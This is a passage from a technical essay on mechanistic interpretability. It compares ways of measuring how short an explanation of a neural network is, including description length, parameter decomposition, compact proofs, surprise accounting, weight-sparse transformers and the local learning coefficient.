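This answers the charge of arbitrariness only for a finite list of well-behaved statistical models. Neural networks, including SAEs, generally don't meet these conditions. For example, a feature that never activates can point in any direction without affecting the fit. Researchers have developed a version of the principle for such models. But even a perfect code would not identify the network's real units, because MDL, as Grünwald presents it, is a strategy for finding useful regularities and does not assume that any of the candidate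 models is true.

Analysts can try several reasonable codes and see whether the ranking changes. The ranking of hidden activations over MLP-output coordinates holds up easily. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates, and neither basis needs a learned dictionary. Suppose one circuit has 200 neurons and the other has 20,000 output coordinates, chosen from all 32 layers of Llama. With 8-bit values, the neurons take about 4,100 bits to describe and the coordinates about 241,000, a ratio of nearly 60. If we ignore the values and count only the bits that name the neurons or coordinates, the ratio is still 32.

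Comparisons between neurons and features are much less secure. In the Llama-sized example, which basis gave the shorter description depended on the number of prompts and on whose description the directions were counted in, and it might also depend on the tolerated error. Description length makes these choices explicit and measures their effects in bits, so two analysts who disagree can find out which assumption divides them, though not which assumption is right. An analyst who reports that features give the shorter description should therefore state the code, the tolerated error and the number of inputs that share the dictionary.

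## What should a short explanation describe: activations, weights or computation?

A short description of a network's activations leaves out how the network computes them. A list of active features might include "Dallas" and, a few layers later, "Texas", without showing which weights produced the second from the first. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe the weights instead. They call the description length of the weights used on an input "merely a proxy measure" for what researchers want, which is a short description of the computation itself, meaning the nonlinear steps that turn the input into an output. Two sets of weights can take the same number of bits to describe, but one can be much harder to follow once a nonlinearity combines its outputs.

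### Dividing the weights into components

Their method grew out of *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for components, vectors of the same length, that meet three conditions:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it involves few layers and has low rank.

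The rank of a matrix is the number of separate read-and-write operations it performs. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ performs one, which reads the dot product of the input with v and writes u scaled by that number.

The January 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the top few components and trains them to reproduce the original output. Its ideal loss is a description length. With C components, the cost of an input x is

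L(x) = sum of (log₂ C + α × rank) over the components active on x

The first term names the component, and the second describes its contribution at α bits for each unit of rank. (Training uses smoother substitutes for these quantities, because a count has no useful gradient.)

The analyst's choice of α determines how finely the method divides the network. With α = 0, the shortest description has a single component, the whole network. With a very large α, every component has rank one. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and two rank-one components are each active on 100 inputs. Describing them separately takes 200 × (10 + α) bits. Merging them gives a rank-two component that is active whenever either of them was. If α is 10, merging saves bits when the two are active together on at least 67 inputs. If α is 100, they must be active together on at least 96. So in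 the same network, a pair active together on 80 inputs is one component when α is 10 and two when α is 100.

The method worked on small networks whose mechanisms were known. One had learned to approximate 100 functions, one for each input, with only 50 neurons, too few for each function to have its own. The method found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function. But every component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed too much computing power for language models. The analyst also had to guess in advance how many components an input needs.

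### Why every combination has to work

A decomposition can add up to the weights and need only one component per input, yet reveal nothing about the network. For example, a network might have a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and training data that contain only the inputs 1 and 2. An analyst could invent one component with weight 2 for the first input, another with weight 2 for the second, and a leftover component with weight −2. The three add up to the original weight (2 + 2 − 2 = 2), and each input's own component gives the right answer by itself.

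With a million training inputs, the analyst would need a million such components, plus one for whatever is left over. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a giant lookup table of the training data. The analyst could build it without looking inside the network, and it would not cover new inputs.

We can exclude the lookup table by requiring that the output stay the same when we remove any combination of the supposedly unused components, wholly or partly, or keep them all. On input 1, the component for input 2 should be unused, so keeping it should not change the output. But keeping it would make the weight 2 + 2 = 4, and the output would be 4 instead of 2.

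This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second input, the two sets together should give the right output on both. The requirement also discourages the feature splitting that affects SAEs, because narrow copies of a general mechanism would interfere with each other whenever several were left in.

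### From random to adversarial ablation

There are far too many combinations to check, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, sampled them at random. They also replaced the huge components with parameter subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with a g of 1 is therefore left intact, while one with a g of 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. A penalty pushes every g towards 0, so a subcomponent should keep a high importance only if scaling it down would change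 the output.

Random sampling was too weak a test for language models because it rarely produced the combinations of ablations that did severe damage. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination during training. The subcomponents have to withstand that combination as well as the random ones.

VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important too often, because low rank does not guarantee a simple computation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that packs 64 small circuits into layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight, and the weights of each group add to a rank-one matrix. Without the extra penalty, the method could therefore stop at eight subcomponents, one per group. The penalty on a subcomponent that is fully important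 on n tokens is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). This formula gives 25.4 for one subcomponent that is fully important on eight tokens, but a total of 18.6 for two that are each fully important on four, so splitting lowers the penalty. The researchers chose the formula largely by trial and error, and say that the field still lacks a principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

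### How many subcomponents does a language model have?

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, about 10,000 subcomponents were still live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token position, or 2% of the live ones.

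Keeping only the 205 subcomponents with non-zero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so these subcomponents omit much of what it learned later.

The number of live subcomponents hardly depended on how many the researchers made available. When they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many, between 6,500 and 7,000 were live each time. (These figures are lower than 10,000 because they use a different threshold.) The number of live transcoder features, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The stable subcomponent count is some of the best evidence that a count can reflect the network rather than the number of components the analyst makes available. But the count still depends on the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too weak a penalty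 on frequent use tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles.

The subcomponents were much less stable than their number. Between runs with different random seeds, their average best cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.52 for the directions they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, at 0.81 for ordinary ones and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. Two analysts could therefore agree that the model has about 7,000 subcomponents but disagree about what most of them are. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions.

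This instability also weakens another piece of evidence against splitting. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition matched more than one in the largest, compared with 57% for transcoders. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and if subcomponents from different runs typically reach only about that level, many will have no match, let alone two.

### Comparing subcomponents with transcoder features

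It isn't obvious how many transcoder features one subcomponent should count as, so Bushnaq and colleagues measured sparsity in three ways: active units per transcoder or weight matrix, active units needed to reconstruct one MLP layer's output, and total parameters in the active units. The second measure accounts for cross-layer features writing to several layers and for VPD dividing each MLP layer into two matrices. When they replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD harmed the model's predictions less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, by all three measures.

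Much of this lead came from a difference in training. VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a clear lead. In one test, transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

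Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. Some were trained on the original model's residual stream. When they were given a stream that contained the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by about 3. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. So the comparison gives little reason to think that weights have a shorter description than activations, but good reason to think that VPD's description stays closer to what the original layers do.

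### Six subcomponents or 150?

VPD does not fully meet its own requirement about combinations of ablations. The researchers tested it with new adversaries that searched for harmful combinations but could ablate only parts that VPD had marked as less than fully important. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, which means the predictions had collapsed.

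Complete robustness to ablation may be too much to require. If 100 inactive circuits each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, the noise cancels out. An adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of +0.5, although none of the circuits has a real role in the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying way to decide how much robustness to require, and suggest using the ablations an analyst might realistically make as a guide.

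The way we treat the rest of the network when testing a circuit can greatly change the circuit's size. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. When they removed everything outside the circuit, as in an ordinary test of faithfulness, they needed only six subcomponents. When an adversary could choose how much of everything else to leave in, they needed 150.

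The six form two readable paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. By themselves they predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, and they also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But when the adversary controls the rest, the probability falls below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger circuit.

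Both circuits use the same model, prompt and units, but one is 25 times larger than the other. The small one identifies a route that can produce the answer. The large one also includes parts that keep other routes from producing a different answer, which may be why the small circuit gives the answer a higher probability than the full model does. Six units are a fair answer if an analyst wants to know how "princess" leads to "her". They are far too few to account for everything the prediction depends on, and even 150 may be too few, since the adversary took only four steps. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, which relied on removing everything outside the circuit at once.

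### One behaviour across several heads

A behaviour that seems spread out across attention heads can look compact when described in subcomponents. Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In the second layer of this model, one of the six heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token on average, but most of the others also attend to recent tokens, so an analyst who counts heads would call the behaviour distributed.

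Bushnaq and colleagues traced it to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens and have substantial weight in several heads. Their combined effect on attention is strongest between neighbouring tokens and weakens or reverses at longer distances. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent in the layer made no visible difference.

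The pair explains where these heads attend, but not what they copy. The heads seem to read largely different information from the previous token, and the layer has 226 live subcomponents for reading it and 97 for writing it. Two subcomponents is therefore the size of only one step in the behaviour. The query subcomponent is also used outside that step, where it combines with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks.

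A VPD subcomponent can also span all the heads in a layer and still count as one. A mechanism spread across six heads is therefore as simple as a mechanism in one head if we count subcomponents, but more complex if we count heads.

Rank-one pieces have one clear advantage over neurons and coordinates. Rotating the residual stream or duplicating a neuron can change how many coordinates or neurons are active, but it turns each rank-one matrix into another rank-one matrix, and removing that matrix has the same effect on the output as before. A good decomposition therefore stays good and keeps the same number of pieces, though a new training run might not find the same ones.

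### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

VPD's adversary may miss the worst combination of ablations, but a mathematical proof has to account for it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to score explanations. It turns each explanation into a calculation on the model's weights that gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation should make the calculation short and the guarantee close to the true accuracy. The calculation's length is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, so it measures computation more directly than a count of nodes does.

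They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.9% of the time on average. The head attends much more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The simplest proof ignores all this and runs the model on every possible input. Other proofs use more of the explanation:

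| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The model's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues show that the model is right on any input if it is right on all the similar inputs of this kind. The sub-cubic proof is another sixteen times shorter. It groups all the numbers well below the largest and treats each one as if it were the most harmful in the group.

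The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately true, and the proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out. In effect, this ablates the unexplained part by replacing it with the most damaging values possible. The results also support reading the guarantee as a measure of how well an explanation fits. Some of the proofs treat the matrix of attention scores as if it had rank one. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be tighter for models whose matrix was closer to rank one.

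Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method can evaluate any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. So in principle it could compare an explanation in terms of neurons with one in terms of features, without a rule for converting between them. But it measures both accuracy and proof length, and neither the cubic nor the sub-cubic proof is better on both. An analyst still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

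The score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Part of the sub-cubic proof finds the worst case of a sum of two terms that share a variable. Treating the terms separately is quick but too pessimistic, because the worst case for each may assume a different value of the shared variable. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average of one term into the other. Without that step, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, even though the proof used about the same number of operations and the same understanding of the model.

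A more serious obstacle is that small errors build up. The attention matrix is a product of several other matrices, and a rank-one approximation of the whole product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice. If so, proofs for deep networks could be long even when the main mechanism is simple, though these experiments covered only one-layer models.

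### Counting coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, proposes heuristic explanations as a weaker standard than proof. A heuristic explanation is a mathematical argument that supports an estimate without guaranteeing it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes a way to score one. Much like a two-part code, surprise accounting adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once we accept the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin toss carries one bit.

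For example, take a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, we treat TRUE and FALSE as equally likely for each output, so each TRUE carries one bit of surprise and the total is 256 bits. Suppose we then see that the final gate is an OR of two signals, P and Q. If we assume that each is TRUE half the time and that they are independent, we expect the output to be TRUE three quarters of the time. The total surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

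Next, we notice that P is true when the first two inputs differ, and Q is true when they are equal. One of them always holds, so the output is no longer surprising. We still have to account for the coincidence that Q depends on the same pair of inputs as P. There are 28 possible pairs, so this adds log₂ 28, or 4.8 bits. Specifying that Q tests whether the inputs are equal, rather than whether they differ, adds another bit. The total is now 5.8 bits. ARC's worked example is a more complicated circuit that is also TRUE on all 256 inputs, and its final explanation comes to 23 bits.

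If we applied minimum description length to the circuit's 256 outputs alone, the best hypothesis would be "always TRUE". This describes the function perfectly but doesn't explain how the circuit computes it. Surprise accounting measures how well we can explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE, so an explanation has to refer to the circuit's wiring.

The analyst still has to decide what counts as a coincidence. We counted 4.8 bits for the shared inputs because we assumed Q was equally likely to depend on any pair. If neighbouring gates in such circuits share their inputs half the time, the same fact takes only one bit to describe. For a trained network, we would need to know which patterns in the weights are surprising, and that depends on what training usually produces.

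An explanation can also be judged by its predictions, without measuring how complex its parts are. *Heuristic explanations*, Shallow Review's overview of this line of research, describes the current goal as estimating properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on random samples would. Analysts could apply the same test to explanations that describe a network in different units.

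## What part of circuit size belongs to the network itself?

If circuit size reflected only the analyst's choices, the same choices would give about the same size for any two networks equally good at a task. We can test this by changing the network while keeping the units, the ablation and the required performance fixed.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran such a test at OpenAI. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream (called channels), which discourages the model from spreading one concept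 over many channels.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The researchers defined a node as a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single residual channel that a layer reads or writes, and an edge as a nonzero weight between two nodes.

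A trained mask found each circuit by switching nodes on or off, with penalties for both task errors and the number of nodes kept. Removed nodes were fixed at their average activations over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. This search found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution did.

Gao and colleagues then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well. At any task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers made the sparse models wider without adding nonzero weights, the models predicted code better and their circuits shrank further.

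However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and making a model of fixed size sparser makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in 2026.

### Closing a string with nine edges

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model then closes the string with a double mark if the value is positive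 and a single mark if it is negative.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could trace it from the weights without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits are more entangled. One that tracks how deeply lists are nested has six main channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network.

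The nesting circuit measures depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This led to the surprising prediction that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the sparse model, but weaker evidence that the dense models use the same one, because many ways of tracking brackets could fail on long lists.

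### Why counting edges favours sparse models

Part of the 16-fold difference could come from removing nodes but not individual edges before counting the edges. Suppose two circuits each have 40 channels that feed 40 neurons. In a dense model, every channel has a nonzero weight to every neuron, which makes 1,600 edges. In a sparse model there might be 100. The dense circuit then counts as 16 times larger, even if most of its extra weights do nothing useful.

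An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, discusses "interference weights", which connect features only because the features share a limited number of dimensions. These connections are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour, and dense models may well contain many of them. If researchers could identify and remove them, they might find a much sparser network inside the dense one.

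The sparse models' advantage doesn't depend entirely on counting edges, though. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on short stories, but counted nodes instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and by a smaller margin.

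### Did pruning find the circuits or create them?

Drori also found that the pruning method can produce a small circuit for something the model never learned to do. In the ordinary version of one task, the model reads a sentence about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". Drori changed the required answers to "is" for men and "when" for women. Pruning still produced a circuit with over 95% accuracy, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task. Finding a circuit that small evidently doesn't prove that the original model contains a mechanism for the task.

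In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model 100 times, using only sentences about one man and one woman. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences about two people of the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of these wrong. Those circuits apparently picked the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender, which is right only when the genders differ.

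Normalisation explains some of this, because it amplifies whatever pruning leaves behind, as it does in self-repair. So a few nodes that have little effect in the full model can determine the pruned model's answer. When Drori kept the normalisation at its original scale, reaching a given loss took much larger circuits.

These results are less direct evidence against Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori mostly used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation did. Gao and colleagues also checked that ablating their circuits severely damaged performance. Pruning can exploit the same loopholes in a dense model, so the loopholes alone do not explain why sparse models have smaller circuits, though they could be easier to exploit in one kind of model than in the other. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a stricter test of faithfulness.

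### Is the dense model complicated, or only written that way?

Even with a perfect test of faithfulness, the comparison would count each model's own channels. Training that sets individual weights to zero gives the sparse model's channels a special role, but we have much less reason to expect a dense model's channels to be the right units.

Rotating a sparse transformer's residual stream, for example, would leave its predictions unchanged, but a neuron that used to read one channel might then read all 2,048, and a search over channels would find a much larger circuit. (Gao and colleagues' models also limit the number of active channels, so we would have to apply that limit in the original coordinates.)

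So the 16-fold difference is good evidence that the sparse model is simple in its own channels, but it does not show that the dense model has no equally short description in another basis.

The same limitation applies to evidence about single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rules worked reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, but rotating a sparse model would mix those weights too.

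In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) show how a dense layer can hide a simpler description. They trained a small language model in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once. They then trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons, and each original neuron was spread over about 20 dense ones. A mechanism that uses one neuron in the original layer could therefore involve about 20 in the dense one, although the two layers compute nearly the same function.

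Current methods might not recover the simpler description. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the original sparse layer, with the correct number of features and the correct number active. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Failing to find a small circuit in a dense model is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

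### Rewriting a dense model with sparse weights

For a fair control, we would rewrite the dense model in the best basis we can find, without changing what it computes. We would then apply the same search and faithfulness test to both models, and include the size of the new basis's description in the comparison.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this. It approximates each weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B both contain many zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from some coordinates and writes to others. The unit's edges are the nonzero entries in that column and row.

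Yan and colleagues rewrote all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small in this way and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both models had about 27 million nonzero weights. The rewritten GPT-2 had a loss of 3.90, but adjusting its nonzero values reduced the loss to 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of the model trained to be sparse.

The model trained to be sparse and the rewritten dense model had about equally small circuits on two tasks, choosing a later year and choosing a pronoun. On the Mary-and-John task and a task about Python documentation, ablating the sparse model's circuits barely hurt its performance or even improved it, while ablating the rewritten model's circuits did hurt performance, as it should if the model relies on them. An ordinary dense model rewritten in suitable units can therefore have circuits at least as good as those of a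 model trained to be sparse.

This weakens but doesn't refute the case for treating the 16-fold difference as a fact about the networks. Only about 68% of the weights in these models were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and nobody has shown that GPT-2 can be rewritten that sparsely. Adjusting the nonzero values also changed the network slightly, so the circuits belong to a close approximation of GPT-2.

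In a separate experiment on one matrix, Yan and colleagues tried exact dense rewritings, whose factors had no zeros. These needed more edges than the sparse version, so adding intermediate units is not enough to make circuits small. But this result follows partly from how edges are counted. The matrix connects 3,072 neurons to 768 output coordinates, so every intermediate unit in an exact dense rewriting has 3,840 edges, however simple its role.

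Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They then changed the sparse channel that encodes the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect. These preliminary results suggest that the dense model also represents the type of quotation mark along some direction, but not that it closes strings with nine edges.

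### A measure of complexity without units

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, can measure a network's complexity without choosing units. The measure is based on how precisely we have to set the network's parameters to keep its loss low.

Let w* be the trained parameters and K(w) the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the loss at w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters for which K(w) is at most ε. As ε shrinks, this volume behaves like

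V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The constant c and the whole number m matter less for small ε. Two losses with a single parameter show how it works:

| Excess loss | Values of w within tolerance | Length of the range at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |

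The w⁴ loss is flatter near zero, so its range shrinks more slowly as we tighten the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 16 divides the range by four for w², so we need two more bits to specify w. For w⁴, it divides the range by two, and we need only one more bit.

When each of d parameters contributes a separate squared term to the loss, the local learning coefficient (LLC) is d/2. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. We can think of the LLC as roughly half the number of parameters that affect the loss, except that a parameter can count for less than one.

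### Which reparameterisations leave the LLC unchanged?

Rescaling a parameter does not change the LLC. If w = 10u, the loss w² becomes 100u², and the range of acceptable values of u is a tenth as wide at every tolerance. This changes c but not λ. Any smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse also leaves λ unchanged, because it stretches or shrinks small volumes by a limited factor. So rotating the residual stream, or doubling an attention head's queries and halving its keys, does not change the LLC, though this can greatly change how many coordinates are active.

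Reparameterizing a network can change its local learning coefficient (LLC) if the inverse of the reparameterization is not smooth. Suppose w = u³. Every w still corresponds to exactly one u, but the loss w² becomes u⁶, and the LLC falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The same function can therefore have different LLCs in two architectures, even if both can compute exactly the same set of functions. The LLC depends on how the architecture maps parameters to functions, though it doesn't require a choice of units.

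### From volume to bits

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the LLC to description length. In its two-part code, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis depends on what fraction of the parameter space gives nearly the same predictions. If that fraction is 1/1,024, stating the hypothesis takes 10 bits.

With n data points, the best tolerance is about 1/n, because the data cannot reliably distinguish hypotheses that are closer together. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume formula gives a cost of about λ log n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a code whose excess length, compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data, is

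λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

For a million data points, log₂ n is about 20, so the leading term is about 10 bits for the w² loss and 5 bits for w⁴. The analyst does not have to choose a dictionary, because the architecture and its parameters determine the code. But the theorem assumes that the data points are independent and the network can represent their distribution exactly. Language models satisfy these conditions only approximately, if at all.

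The same reasoning suggests how far we can compress a network by rounding its weights. With d weights and a grid of spacing h, each cell of the grid has volume hᵈ. If a cell has to fit into the region of acceptable parameters, h can be at most about ε^(λ/d), so

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

A network with a higher LLC should therefore need a finer grid.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at different stages of training. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC. The LLC accounted for at least 98% of the variation within each model, although they left some checkpoints out of the fits.

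Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. With low-rank approximations of the matrices, models with higher LLCs mostly needed to keep more parameters, but the relation was looser and levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight mostly gave the expected trend, while adding equal noise to every weight gave more complicated results. The results of removing attention heads were too erratic to compare.

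The close fit for rounding is encouraging, but the LLC and the number of values needed could both rise because the model is learning more. The estimated LLC increases steadily during training for most of the models, and Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted compressibility against the training step instead of the LLC. Comparing models with the same loss and amount of training but different LLCs would be more convincing.

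The formula also fails to predict the number of bits. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, so with at least 14 million weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than 0.0001 bits per weight. Yet rounding each weight to one of only two values takes one bit per weight. The formula omits smaller terms and is meant for small tolerances, but the LLC estimates are probably also far too low.

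### Why estimates of the LLC are delicate

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Researchers instead sample parameters near w* with small random steps, favouring those with low loss, and calculate

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where nβ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the samples are accurate, this gives exactly 1/2 for the w² loss and 1/4 for w⁴. But in a large network the samples would wander away, so researchers add a pull towards w* with strength γ.

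This pull makes the estimate depend on the scale of the parameters. For the Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. With ideal sampling, these settings give an estimate of 30/(60 + 300), or about 0.08, for the loss w², and 3,000/(6,000 + 300), or about 0.48, for the loss 100w². The true LLC is 1/2 in both cases. Rescaling the parameters may therefore change the estimate that researchers report, even though it doesn't change the LLC.

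Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are unrealistic for large networks and sensitive to such settings. They therefore mainly compare checkpoints of one model, with the settings held fixed. This is reasonable if the bias stays about the same during training, but they cannot yet verify that it does.

### From a whole network to one behaviour

The LLC describes a whole network on a particular set of data, while a circuit describes one behaviour. Two networks with the same LLC could divide their complexity among behaviours quite differently. Researchers have therefore developed refined versions of the LLC that restrict the data or the weights. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2024 study by George Wang and others that used a refined LLC to examine how attention heads specialise during training.

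We can restrict the data by measuring the loss only on examples of one behaviour. Suppose a network's excess loss is w₁² on English text and w₂² on computer code. Its LLC is 1 on an equal mixture of the two. On English alone, w₂ has no effect and the LLC is 1/2. This version still requires no list of units. However, a network trained on many kinds of text is rarely at a minimum for just one of them, so some small changes to its weights will lower its loss on that kind. Those changes make the excess loss negative, and the volume then no longer has such a simple meaning.

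We restrict the weights by varying one group, such as those in a single attention head, and holding the others fixed. This brings back the problem of choosing units. Suppose the excess loss is (w₁ + w₂)². If we vary either weight alone, its LLC is 1/2, so both seem to matter. But we could describe the same network by the sum s = w₁ + w₂ and the difference t = w₁ − w₂. The excess loss is then s², so s has an LLC of 1/2 and t has an LLC of 0. An analyst would count two important parameters in the first description and one in the second, even though the LLC of the whole network is 1/2 in both.

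Whole attention heads are safer groups than single weights, because rotating the residual stream mixes the weights within each head but doesn't mix the heads with each other. But the coefficients of several heads need not add up to the network's coefficient, just as the coefficients of w₁ and w₂ don't.

Researchers could also measure the LLC of a weight-sparse model and a dense model with the same loss. A lower LLC in the sparse model would suggest that its small circuits reflect more than a convenient set of channels. But researchers would first have to decide whether the zero weights are free to vary. If so, those weights count as parameters that have to be set precisely. If the zero weights are fixed, the two models have different parameter spaces, which alone could explain a difference in LLC.

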